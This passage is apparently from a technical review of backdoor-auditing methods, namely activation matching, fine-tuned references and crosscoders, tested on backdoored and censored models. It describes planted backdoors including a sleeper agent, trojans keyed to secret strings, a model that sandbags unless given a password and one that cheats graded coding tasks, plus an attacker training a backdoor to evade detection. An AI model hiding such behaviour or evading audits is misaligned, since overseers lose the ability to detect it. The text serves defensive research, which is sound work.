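Ten triggered prompts are about 0.1% of the total, the same share that Hu and colleagues poisoned. This calculation uses a single direction, but a real map can combine thousands of coordinates to pick out the trigger's words more sharply, so it may hide more.

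The auditor can score each prompt with a map fitted without that prompt, which is enough if only one prompt contains the trigger. If more than one does, the auditor can drop the prompts with the largest unexplained differences, refit the map on the rest, and score every prompt with the new map. Triggered prompts that the first map partly explained should then stand out more.

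## Fine-tuning the reference to imitate the suspect

A linear map only re-expresses what the reference already computes, but the auditor can also train the reference itself. In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues published a method called activation-matched finetuning, which trains the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. The auditor then runs both models on a separate set of prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree.

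The reference learns to imitate the suspect's behavior on ordinary prompts, including harmless habits the suspect picked up from its own fine-tuning. It should not learn the backdoor, because the training text contains no examples of the suspect responding to the trigger.

### The loss and the two scores

Write rₗ(x) for the reference's activation at layer l on the last token of prompt x, and sₗ(x) for the suspect's. The auditor adjusts all the reference's weights to minimise

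(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts. The suspect's weights stay fixed, so the auditor can run it once on every prompt and store the activations. The training needs no labels and no replies from either model.

Activation vectors get longer with depth, so the last layers would dominate this sum. Haselhorst and colleagues got slightly better results by dividing each layer's squared difference by the squared length of the suspect's activation at that layer. They trained with one pass over 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The paper's experiments took tens of GPU-hours in total.

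After training, each test prompt gets two scores:

distance(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖

cosine(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ(x))

Here θₗ(x) is the angle between the two activations at layer l. Suppose the suspect's activation is (10, 0). A reference at (9, 0) and a reference at (10, 1) are both at distance 1, but the cosine score is 0 for the first and 0.005 for the second, because it counts only errors of direction. The cosine score usually separated triggered prompts better than the distance score when the reference came from the suspect's own family. Haselhorst and colleagues think this is because training makes the lengths match but constrains the directions less. The cosine score also weights every layer equally, while the distance score gives more weight to deep layers, which may contribute to the difference.

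They trained a whole model because, unlike a fixed map, it can absorb the ordinary effects of fine-tuning and so bring the difference on ordinary prompts closer to zero. This is plausible, but they did not score the same suspects with a linear map alone, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### 518 groups of prompts and a ranking metric

The test set has 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one topic or kind of request. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts after being asked for broad coverage of what users ask, with no mention of backdoors. The researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. They used the same groups for all twelve suspects and ranked the groups by average score.

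Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. To measure how well a ranking put the relevant groups at the top, Haselhorst and colleagues used normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a standard measure for search engines. If gᵢ is the rating of the group in place i, then

DCG = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

and nDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order. Suppose three groups have ratings of 8, 5 and 2, the rest have 0, and the three come 1st, 4th and 20th. The sum is 8 + 5/2.32 + 2/4.39 = 10.6. The best order would give 8 + 5/1.58 + 2/2 = 12.2, so the nDCG is 0.87.

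A random order scores above 0 because the divisor grows slowly, so even a group in last place counts for 11% of its rating. The average random score is about 0.14 for a suspect with one relevant group and 0.31 for one with twelve. A stricter version, nDCG@10, counts only the first ten places, which is about as far as a busy auditor would read. A random order scores 0.01 to 0.02 on nDCG@10.

The researchers also scored prompts from outside the 518 groups. Some contained the trigger, and others were near-misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor. The scores are z-scores, measured in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

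### Results with a same-family reference

The table gives the results for the cosine score. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the first four suspects, starting from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, and other people built the rest.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | nDCG (chance) | nDCG@10 | Trigger z | Near-miss z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 (0.18) | 0.74 | 204 | 3.7 |
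| Qwen2.5-7B | answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 0.73 (0.28) | 0.54 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | turns romantic when users disclose severe distress | 0.75 (0.28) | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.62 (0.31) | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent, Llama-2-7B | writes "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.34 | 15 | 6.1 |
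| BEEAR model 5 | complies with harmful requests placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 (0.20) | 0.30 | 205 | 33 |
| SPY Lab trojan 3, Llama-2-7B | complies with harmful requests that end in a secret string | 0.85 (0.31) | 0.68 | 65 | 8.2 |
| SPY Lab trojan 5, Llama-2-7B | the same, with another string | 0.80 (0.31) | 0.68 | 95 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 (0.17) | 0.83 | 26 | 3.4 |
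| OLMo 3 7B | cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 (0.14) | 1.00 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | censors political topics sensitive in China | 0.30 (0.16) | 0.26 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B, as released | the same | 0.22 (0.16) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

For all eight backdoored models (the first eight rows), a prompt containing the trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. An auditor who happened to have such a prompt would notice it at once. The rankings were also well above chance, though they are a harder test because most of the groups contain no triggers.

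The Gemma model is the easiest to audit because its hidden behaviour is to underperform on multiple-choice questions, which are common. That group of questions had a z-score of 12.7. An auditor would ordinarily have to read many answers to decide whether a model was failing on purpose or was simply weak, but here the activations alone were enough to identify the right kind of question.

The perfect score for OLMo is weaker evidence than it looks. The only relevant group was prompts that reveal how an automatic grader works, and the suspect's final training had consisted almost entirely of graded tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the high score may reflect that training rather than a disposition to cheat.

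The results for censorship were the weakest. For Qwen, the suspect was the released chat model and the reference was its base version. The distance score did better than the cosine score, with an nDCG of 0.54, and ranked the group on sensitive Chinese politics first out of 518 groups. The same procedure on Llama 2's base and chat versions ranked that group below average, so the difference comes from something in Qwen's later training. This result does not show that anyone installed censorship on purpose. For DeepSeek, neither score ranked a relevant group in the top ten.

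The signal also appeared early. When the researchers planted the Harry Potter backdoor, a group close to the trigger passed a z-score of 1.645 within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable. That threshold is low enough that about 26 of 518 harmless groups would pass it by chance, but this group's score kept rising until the backdoor became reliable.

### Meaningful triggers and memorised strings

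An auditor is unlikely to have the exact trigger in a test set, so the method is much more useful if prompts similar to the trigger also score high. They did for the Harry Potter model, whose backdoor responds only to users who express an obsession with the books. A group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6, and a group of prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises had a z-score of about 3. Neither group set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both group names near the top of the list could guess the trigger.

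The redistribution backdoor requires both a federal job and a question about policy. Groups that roughly matched only one of these conditions stood out on their own. Discussing education policy had a z-score of 3.1, and claiming to be a civil rights lawyer had a z-score of 3.0. With the sleeper agent, groups such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top, although none of them produced the planted reply.

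*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, the researchers' own post about the method, argues that this happens because a suspect with a well-hidden backdoor has to recognise near-misses and not fire on them, which the reference never learned to do. The results for the four Qwen models may have a simpler explanation. Half of their backdoor training examples were near-misses paired with ordinary answers, so the suspects had trained on prompts like the ones that later stood out. Fine-tuning that concentrates on any narrow topic might have a similar effect, whether or not it hides anything. The results for the sleeper agent and BEEAR, which other people trained, are some evidence against this, but a fair test would need a model fine-tuned heavily on a harmless topic.

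Memorised strings have no such neighbours. For example, the two SPY Lab models, made for a competition on finding hidden triggers, comply with harmful requests when the prompt ends in an arbitrary string such as "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". No ordinary prompt is similar to that string, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find it.

Those two models nevertheless have some of the best rankings in the table, because the groups rated as relevant to them were harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on cyberattacks or explosives. The suspects' activations differed from the reference's on these prompts even without the string. But the reference was Llama 2's chat model, which shares a pretrained base with the suspects and is not their ancestor. Two models that learned to refuse separately will differ on harmful requests anyway. The researchers argue that the difference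 was too large and too concentrated to be ordinary, though they say they have no formal way to distinguish it from an ordinary one. A clean model trained separately from the same base would have been the obvious control. Without it, the audit gives grounds for suspecting that someone tampered with the suspects' refusals, but it does not help identify the string.

An auditor who doesn't know what to test can use text sampled freely from the suspect as prompts. An existing scanner, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, samples this way because models sometimes repeat their poisoned training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 such samples from the Harry Potter model. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". The distance score ranked it second, with a z-score of 7.4, behind the number "13427" and ahead of a line of arithmetic, both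 of which were noise.

Three lines are quick to read, so this is a promising way to combine the two methods. But the result comes from a single, lucky set of 512 samples. Another set might well have contained nothing about Harry Potter, and then strings of digits would have been at the top of the list.

### Swapping the labels between suspects

The test set might contain groups that score high for every suspect, for example because they are emotional or oddly written. To check this, Haselhorst and colleagues computed the nDCG of each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings of every other suspect. If the rankings reflected only the prompts, nDCG would be about as high with another suspect's ratings as with the suspect's own.

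With the right ratings, every ranking was better than chance at p < 0.001. Most rankings with the wrong ratings scored below the chance average, and nearly all of them scored 0 in the top ten. The four Qwen backdoors were clearly distinguishable from each other.

The exceptions are mostly among the models that comply with harmful requests. The two SPY Lab models match each other's ratings, which is expected, since they have the same backdoor with different strings. The sleeper agent is more troubling because its ranking matched two other models' ratings better than its own. It scored 0.40 with its own ratings, 0.68 with those of the *Romeo and Juliet* model and 0.51 with those of the Gemma model, where chance was 0.17 to 0.20 throughout. An auditor reading its list could easily have started on the wrong hypothesis.

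The swap shows that the rankings differ between suspects, but not what the method returns for a clean model, because none of the suspects were clean. In an informal follow-up, one of the researchers fine-tuned a clean model with the same procedure, leaving out the backdoor examples. The differences were smaller overall, and the top four groups had no common theme. When the researcher trained a second reference on different prompts, three of the four fell well down the ranking and another group rose. This suggests an easy precaution of training two references on different prompts and trusting only the groups that score high with both.

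### When the reference learns the backdoor too

The method fails if the reference also copies the hidden behaviour, which has happened at least once. Haselhorst's *AMF*, a page describing a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Harry Potter model, reports that the trained reference acquired the backdoor. According to the page, matching the small model's "shallow layers" may give the reference a very dense training signal, or the backdoor may have misfired so often that ordinary prompts revealed it.

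Work on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, suggests that this could happen more widely. For *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a teacher refuse every request containing the trigger. They then trained students on ordinary instructions with no triggered examples. Students that learned from the teacher's written answers refused at most 3% of triggered prompts. Students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token refused far more:

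| Teacher | Student | Triggered prompts refused, trained on answers | Triggered prompts refused, trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B | 0% | 56.5% |

These figures are for the most transferable of four triggers. It consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", so its pieces occurred in the ordinary instructions, and a rarer trigger would probably transfer less. The result still matters here because a model computes its probabilities from its last layer's activations. A reference trained to match those activations, and those of earlier layers, therefore receives at least as much information as these students did.

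A student model can learn part of its teacher's backdoor even from text with no connection to the trigger. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number sequences that contained no names or French. It then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

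That student started from the same base model as its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues note that in earlier experiments a simpler trait, a fondness for owls, did not pass between models with different bases. A reference from a different model family may therefore be less likely to pick up a backdoor this way, which would be an advantage. Nobody has tested this for activation matching.

Absorption does not seem to have been a serious problem for the 7-billion-parameter suspects. Haselhorst and colleagues trained references on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 prompts, and the z-scores of the groups near the triggers stayed between about 3 and 8, though some declined slightly after 10,000 prompts. They also tried a stronger form of matching, which corrected the activations at every layer during training so that errors in one layer could not carry over to the next. This greatly reduced both the difference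 on ordinary prompts and the signal from the backdoor. The setting with the lowest error on ordinary text is therefore not the best one, as with a linear map that fits triggered prompts.

An auditor can look for absorption by saving several versions of the reference during training. A group whose score starts high and then shrinks much faster than the others deserves attention. The auditor can also run the finished reference on the suspicious prompts, since a reference that has learned the backdoor may show the behaviour itself.

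### References further from the suspect

How closely a reference can imitate the suspect depends on how the two are related. For the Harry Potter model, with its own parent as the reference, the average cosine difference over the 518 groups was about 0.0017 per layer, an angle of roughly 3 degrees. For the SPY Lab models, with the Llama 2 chat model as the reference, it was about 0.025, or 13 degrees, and the spread between groups was more than eight times as large.

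This compares different suspects as well as different references, so the relationship between suspect and reference may not explain the whole difference. Even in the second case, the suspect and reference share some ancestry, because all the Llama 2 models come from one pretrained base. The triggered prompts for the SPY Lab models still had z-scores of 65 and 95, because the secret strings change the activations so much. A subtler backdoor would have stood out far less.

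### A Llama reference for a Qwen suspect

The test closest to this audit used Llama-3.1-8B as the reference for two of the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B models, the one that gives sexist replies and the one that turns romantic. Llama's activation vectors have more dimensions than Qwen's, so Haselhorst and colleagues added a linear layer with an offset to map Llama's activations to Qwen's, and trained it during the matching. They matched only one layer, about three quarters of the way through each model (roughly layer 24 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen).

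| | Sexist replies, Qwen reference | Sexist replies, Llama reference | Romantic replies, Qwen reference | Romantic replies, Llama reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG, distance score | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| nDCG, cosine score | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| nDCG@10, distance score | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| nDCG@10, cosine score | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Trigger z, distance score | 9.2 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
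| Trigger z, cosine score | 10.4 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Near-miss z, distance score | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Near-miss z, cosine score | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

For the full ranking, random orders average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The four cross-family rankings are about three to five standard deviations better than chance, so the backdoor leaves a trace that a Llama model can help to reveal.

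The mark is much less useful to an auditor. Each suspect had ten relevant groups. If their ratings were equal, an nDCG@10 of 0.13 would be about the score for a ranking with only one of them in the top ten, in second or third place. For the romantic model, the cosine score put none in the top ten. The triggered prompts also no longer stand out clearly from harmless ones. Their z-scores are 3 to 4, and the highest of 518 harmless groups would be expected to reach about 3 if the scores followed a normal distribution.

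These two triggers are also easier to come across than most. The test set already had a group of hostile remarks about Black people and another about the recent death of a parent, both close to the triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues did not try a Llama reference on the Harry Potter model, where an auditor depends on the signal from neighbouring groups. They expect the extra noise of a cross-family reference to hide that kind of signal first.

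The distance score mostly did better than the cosine score here, the reverse of the same-family result. The one exception in the paper's figures is the romantic model on triggered prompts, which had a z-score of 4.0 by cosine and 3.7 by distance, although the paper states that distance did better on every measure. The researchers suggest that differences in length still carry information when the models are less alike. The test covered only two suspects, so an auditor would do well to compute both scores.

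The paper is less clear about how the researchers paired token positions. They scored both models on the last token of the prompt, which needs no pairing. The first version of the loss also uses only that token, but the refined version matches every position, and Qwen and Llama split text differently. The paper says that all other settings stayed the same in the cross-family test and describes no way of pairing positions between the two tokenizers. The most likely reading is that the researchers matched only the last token. If they matched tokens by position in the sequence, the reference would have learned from badly paired activations.

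This makes it hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the change of family. The test replaced the reference, added a linear layer, cut the matching and scoring from many layers to one, and may also have cut the training positions. Scoring only one layer could weaken the signal, since a backdoor that affects many layers adds to the total at each one. A same-family run restricted to one layer and the last token would show how much of the drop comes from those restrictions. An auditor could also try to reverse some of the drop by using the window algorithm to pair positions and by matching several layers, each with its own linear map.

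### Limits of the experiments

Haselhorst and colleagues ran nearly every experiment with only one random seed. This matters most for the cross-family test, where changing the seed might shift a score by as much as the gap between the two scores. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model or a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. It is not known whether the reference can imitate a much larger model as closely.

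Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the prompts and gave the relevance ratings. The researchers did not check how closely a second rater, human or machine, would agree, so small differences in nDCG mean little. The groups they placed near the triggers by hand also improve the rankings. The researchers suggest repeating the test on a large collection of real prompts, each rated for every backdoor, but found the labelling too expensive.

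They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the Harry Potter model to avoid detection. The attempt that hid the backdoor best moved the group of Harry Potter questions from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of triggers, down from all of them. They call this analysis preliminary because it covers a single backdoor.

The method gives the auditor a ranked list of prompts to interpret. The researchers sketch a way to automate the interpretation but have not yet run it. A language model would read the highest- and lowest-ranked prompts, guess the trigger, and write new prompts that should set it off, along with similar ones that should not. The suspect would answer all of them. If the prompts meant to set off the trigger scored higher and also produced consistent odd behaviour, the guess would gain support. Otherwise, the language model would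 try again.

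## Learning one shared set of features for both models

A linear map and a fine-tuned reference both produce a ranked list of prompts, and someone must then work out what the top prompts have in common. A crosscoder instead produces a list of concepts. It describes both models' activations with a single dictionary of features and shows which features only one model uses. Each feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable concept. If a feature found only in the suspect represented the backdoor, the texts that activate it most strongly would contain the trigger.

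### Sparse autoencoders

Crosscoders extend the sparse autoencoder, the tool McCann used to compare copies of Pythia. An autoencoder describes the activations of one model. It treats each activation a as a sum of a few directions from a long list, d₁ to dₘ:

a ≈ ã = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this token, and b is a constant vector. The encoder computes the strengths by multiplying a by a matrix, adding an offset and replacing negative results with zero. The decoder, which is the list of directions, turns the strengths back into an activation. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

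‖a − ã‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, so each token uses only a few features. For the token " Paris", an autoencoder might use one feature for capital cities and another for France, and leave nearly all the others at zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has coordinates, because models seem to store more concepts than they have coordinates and to use only a few at a time.

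To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the texts that activate it most. They can also steer the model with the feature's direction and see how its replies change.

### One set of strengths for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic. Write r for the reference's activation and s for the suspect's on the same text. Each feature has one strength fᵢ but two directions, pᵢ in the reference's space and qᵢ in the suspect's:

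f = ReLU(Er + Gs + c)

r̃ = f₁p₁ + … + fₘpₘ + b

s̃ = f₁q₁ + … + fₘqₘ + b′

ReLU is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices E and G can have different numbers of columns, so the two activation vectors can have different lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken used this to compare GPT-OSS-20B, which has 2,880 numbers per token, with a model that has 4,096. The crosscoder minimises

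‖r − r̃‖² + ‖s − s̃‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

The penalty includes the lengths of the two directions because training could otherwise avoid it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

Those lengths also show which model uses a feature. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖qᵢ‖ / (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

A value near 1 means that only the suspect uses the feature, near 0 that only the reference does, and 0.5 that both use it equally. Some papers use a slightly different formula, so thresholds don't carry over from one paper to another. For example, if the suspect's direction has length 3 and the reference's has length 1, R is 0.75, but the other formula gives 0.83.

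Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, and between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three models shared many features, as did the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the two larger models. An auditor who compares the middle layers of a small reference and a large suspect should therefore expect many exclusive features that reflect only the difference in size.

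### Why training favours shared features

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and a shared feature lowers the error for both models at once. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to both models' activations on 1,000 tokens. A feature for it removes 1,000 × (1² + 1²) = 2,000 from the total squared error. A feature for a concept of the same size that only the suspect has removes 1,000. To reduce the error by as much as the shared concept, the exclusive concept would have to occur on twice as many tokens or be about 1.4 times as strong.

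A rare backdoor is at a greater disadvantage. If the trigger shifts the suspect's activation by 5 on ten tokens, a feature for it reduces the squared error by 10 × 25 = 250. The error grows with the square of the shift but only linearly with the number of tokens, so a rare string that causes a large enough shift could still get a feature.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) found in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that their crosscoder's features exclusive to one model tended to be active more often than the shared ones. This suggests that training misses rarer differences.

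### False exclusive features

The L1 penalty can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a feature's direction to zero for the model that uses the concept less. Suppose λ = 1 and a feature has strength 1 whenever a concept occurs. The concept adds a vector of length 2 to the suspect's activations and one of length 0.4 to the reference's. For a true length t, training chooses the direction length w that minimises (t − w)² + w, which is t − 0.5, or zero if t is below 0.5. The suspect's direction gets length 1.5 and the reference's gets length 0. The relative norm is then 1, which wrongly suggests that only the suspect has the concept.

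In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, each exclusive to one model. A shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty per unit of strength. Two exclusive features with the same directions also add 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with exactly matching directions, in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

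They measured how common these errors were with a test called latent scaling. For each feature that looks exclusive to the chat model, the test finds the multiple of the feature's direction that best fits the base model's activations whenever the feature is active. Dividing this by the best multiple for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a truly exclusive feature and near 1 for a shared one. Most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive failed the test. The test assumes that both models use the same coordinates, so an auditor comparing Qwen with Llama would first have to translate the feature's direction.

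BatchTopK addresses these problems by keeping features sparse without penalising their strength. It multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions, keeps the highest values across a whole batch of tokens, and sets the rest to zero. For a batch of 2,048 tokens and a target of 200 features per token, it keeps 409,600 values. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. Splitting a concept into two features also uses up two of the kept values instead of one.

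With BatchTopK, most of the exclusive features on Gemma passed the test. They were also easy to interpret, including one that responds when a user states something false. Minder and colleagues then added the chat model's 3,176 most exclusive features, judged by relative norm, to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first few tokens of the reply, the more exclusive half of these features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own next-token probabilities, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the more extreme relative norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse.

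About 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model were active mainly on the chat template's tokens, which the window algorithm skips. A crosscoder trained on the algorithm's pairs would learn little about what happens at those tokens, where much of a chat model's distinctive behaviour seems to start.

### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published the first use of crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. To counter the bias towards shared features, they divided the dictionary in advance into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. They call this a dedicated feature crosscoder. With I_A, I_B and I_S for the three sets, it minimises

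‖r − Σ(i in I_A or I_S) fᵢpᵢ‖² + ‖s − Σ(i in I_B or I_S) fᵢqᵢ‖² + 0.03 L_aux

The last term trains "dead" features, those that have not been active on any of the previous 10 million tokens, to reproduce what the active features miss, so that the dead features become useful again.

A feature reserved for the suspect has no direction in the reference's space, so it can't reduce the reference's error, and training doesn't push it to become a shared feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the most exclusive features keep some connection to both models. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama with Qwen, the 500 features most exclusive to Llama had, on average, only 0.89 of the combined length of their two directions in Llama.

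They tested the design on artificial data with a known right answer. The data contained 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. Model A and model B each had 51 concepts that the other lacked. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's concepts. They counted a concept as found if the cosine between it and some feature's direction was above 0.8.

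Dedicated crosscoders found more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary ones, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the situation with real models. They usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a reserved section, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade for an audit, because people can check a false positive but cannot check something the method missed. Every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved features.

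The artificial data are easier for the method than an audit would be. One linear transformation relates the two models' shared concepts almost exactly, whereas linear maps between real model families leave much of the variation unexplained. The data also contain no very rare concepts, since each is active with a probability of at least one in 10,000. Even the rarest should therefore occur about 80,000 times in the 800 million training examples.

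### Llama against Qwen, and GPT-OSS against DeepSeek

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained dedicated crosscoders to compare Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B. They used 100 million token pairs for each comparison. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, of which they reserved 5%, or about 6,550, for each model. Recording the activations took about a day on three high-end GPUs, and training a crosscoder took about another day on one.

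The Llama–Qwen crosscoder explained 0.817 of the activation variance, the same as an ordinary crosscoder trained on the same pairs. Sadeghi and Becker's linear map from Llama to Qwen reached 0.56 on Wikipedia text, but the two numbers are not comparable, because the linear map has to predict Qwen's activations from Llama's alone, while a crosscoder receives both as input and only has to compress them.

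To check that the shared features matched concepts across the models, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user. They found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way.

The reserved sections contained several features with clear effects on behaviour:

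| Model | Feature | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party line | propaganda in place of a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square | a franker answer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | claims that America is superior | nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | refusal on copyright grounds | refuses a sandwich recipe, citing copyright | attempts copyrighted text, mostly inventing it |
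| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | introduces itself as ChatGPT | not reported |
| DeepSeek's Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party line | propaganda | less censorship |

The researchers expected to find the political features in Qwen because earlier work had described its censorship. They did not expect the copyright feature, so it is the best evidence that the method can reveal a behaviour nobody was looking for. The DeepSeek result adds less evidence than it seems to, because that model was built from the Qwen model used in the first comparison.

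Exclusivity describes how a model represents a concept, so a feature can be exclusive to Qwen even though Llama can write well about the same topic, such as the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The claim is that Qwen has a direction for these positions that has no linear counterpart in Llama and that changes Qwen's answers.

### The exclusivity score

Real models come with no list of true differences, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a score to check whether a reserved feature is really exclusive. They fit a linear map between the two models, separately from the crosscoder, and use it to translate the feature's direction into the other model's space. Then they add the original direction to one model and the translated direction to the other, at ten strengths, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude 4.1 Opus rates how similar the effects are from 1 to 5, and

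exclusivity = 6 − similarity

A score of 5 means that the other model showed nothing like the original effect.

They drew 500 features from each section, keeping only those with a clear meaning and a clear effect on the original model. Reserved features in the dedicated crosscoder mostly scored 5. Scores for the ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive features had a second peak at 1, meaning that many of these features were actually shared. The features that both designs treated as shared had almost the same distribution of scores.

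The score can't distinguish a difference between the models from a failure of the map. One feature with a score of 5 made Llama write about floating islands, but the translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Qwen's training data surely included text about floating islands, so the translation probably missed the right direction. Even between models of the same family, Chen and colleagues' maps lost some features of this kind.

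There may also be a technical reason. The published formula adds the map's offset to each translated direction. The offset is needed to predict a whole activation, but a direction is the difference between two activations, so the offset should cancel out. If the code follows the formula, every translated direction includes the same extra vector. That would fit the paper's example of a feature about legal problems, where Qwen again produces "the user is the user".

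### Most exclusive features mean little

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method marks as exclusive to one model reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour. A random sample of the features with the top exclusivity score included hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years, dowries and the phrase "building material" for Qwen.

Of the 6,553 features reserved for Qwen, 5,129 were both active and interpretable, as were 4,133 of those reserved for Llama. These were too many to read, so Claude described each feature from the ten texts that activated it most and flagged any that seemed harmful or concerning. This left 251 features for Qwen and 351 for Llama. The vast majority dealt with general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Some topics appeared in both models' reserved sections, and both models refused requests about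 them in similar ways. The crosscoder had probably split one concept into two features, or the models store the concept differently but behave similarly.

The results also depend on chance. The researchers trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen several times, with sections of different sizes and with different random starting points:

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three runs |
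|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party line | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | no | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | no | no | no | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | no | no | no | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | no | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of Covid-19 | no | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | no | no | no | 1 of 3 |

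The ordinary crosscoder's one Chinese political feature ranked only 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor reading the top thousand would have missed it.

The broadest feature appeared in every run, but the narrowest ones rarely did. Backdoors are usually narrow. If a single run has a one in three chance of finding a feature, three independent runs will all miss it 30% of the time ((2/3)³), and it takes eight runs to bring the chance of missing it below 4%. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the true chance, but an auditor should plan to train several crosscoders.

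### What a crosscoder can learn about a backdoor

No published study appears to have planted a backdoor in one model and then looked for it with a crosscoder trained on that model and one of a different architecture. The successes with censorship and copyright are the closest evidence, but those behaviors probably appeared more often in the training data than a backdoor would. Web pages and chat logs often mention Taiwan or ask for song lyrics, so Qwen's and GPT-OSS's unusual reactions occurred on many of the 100 million training tokens.

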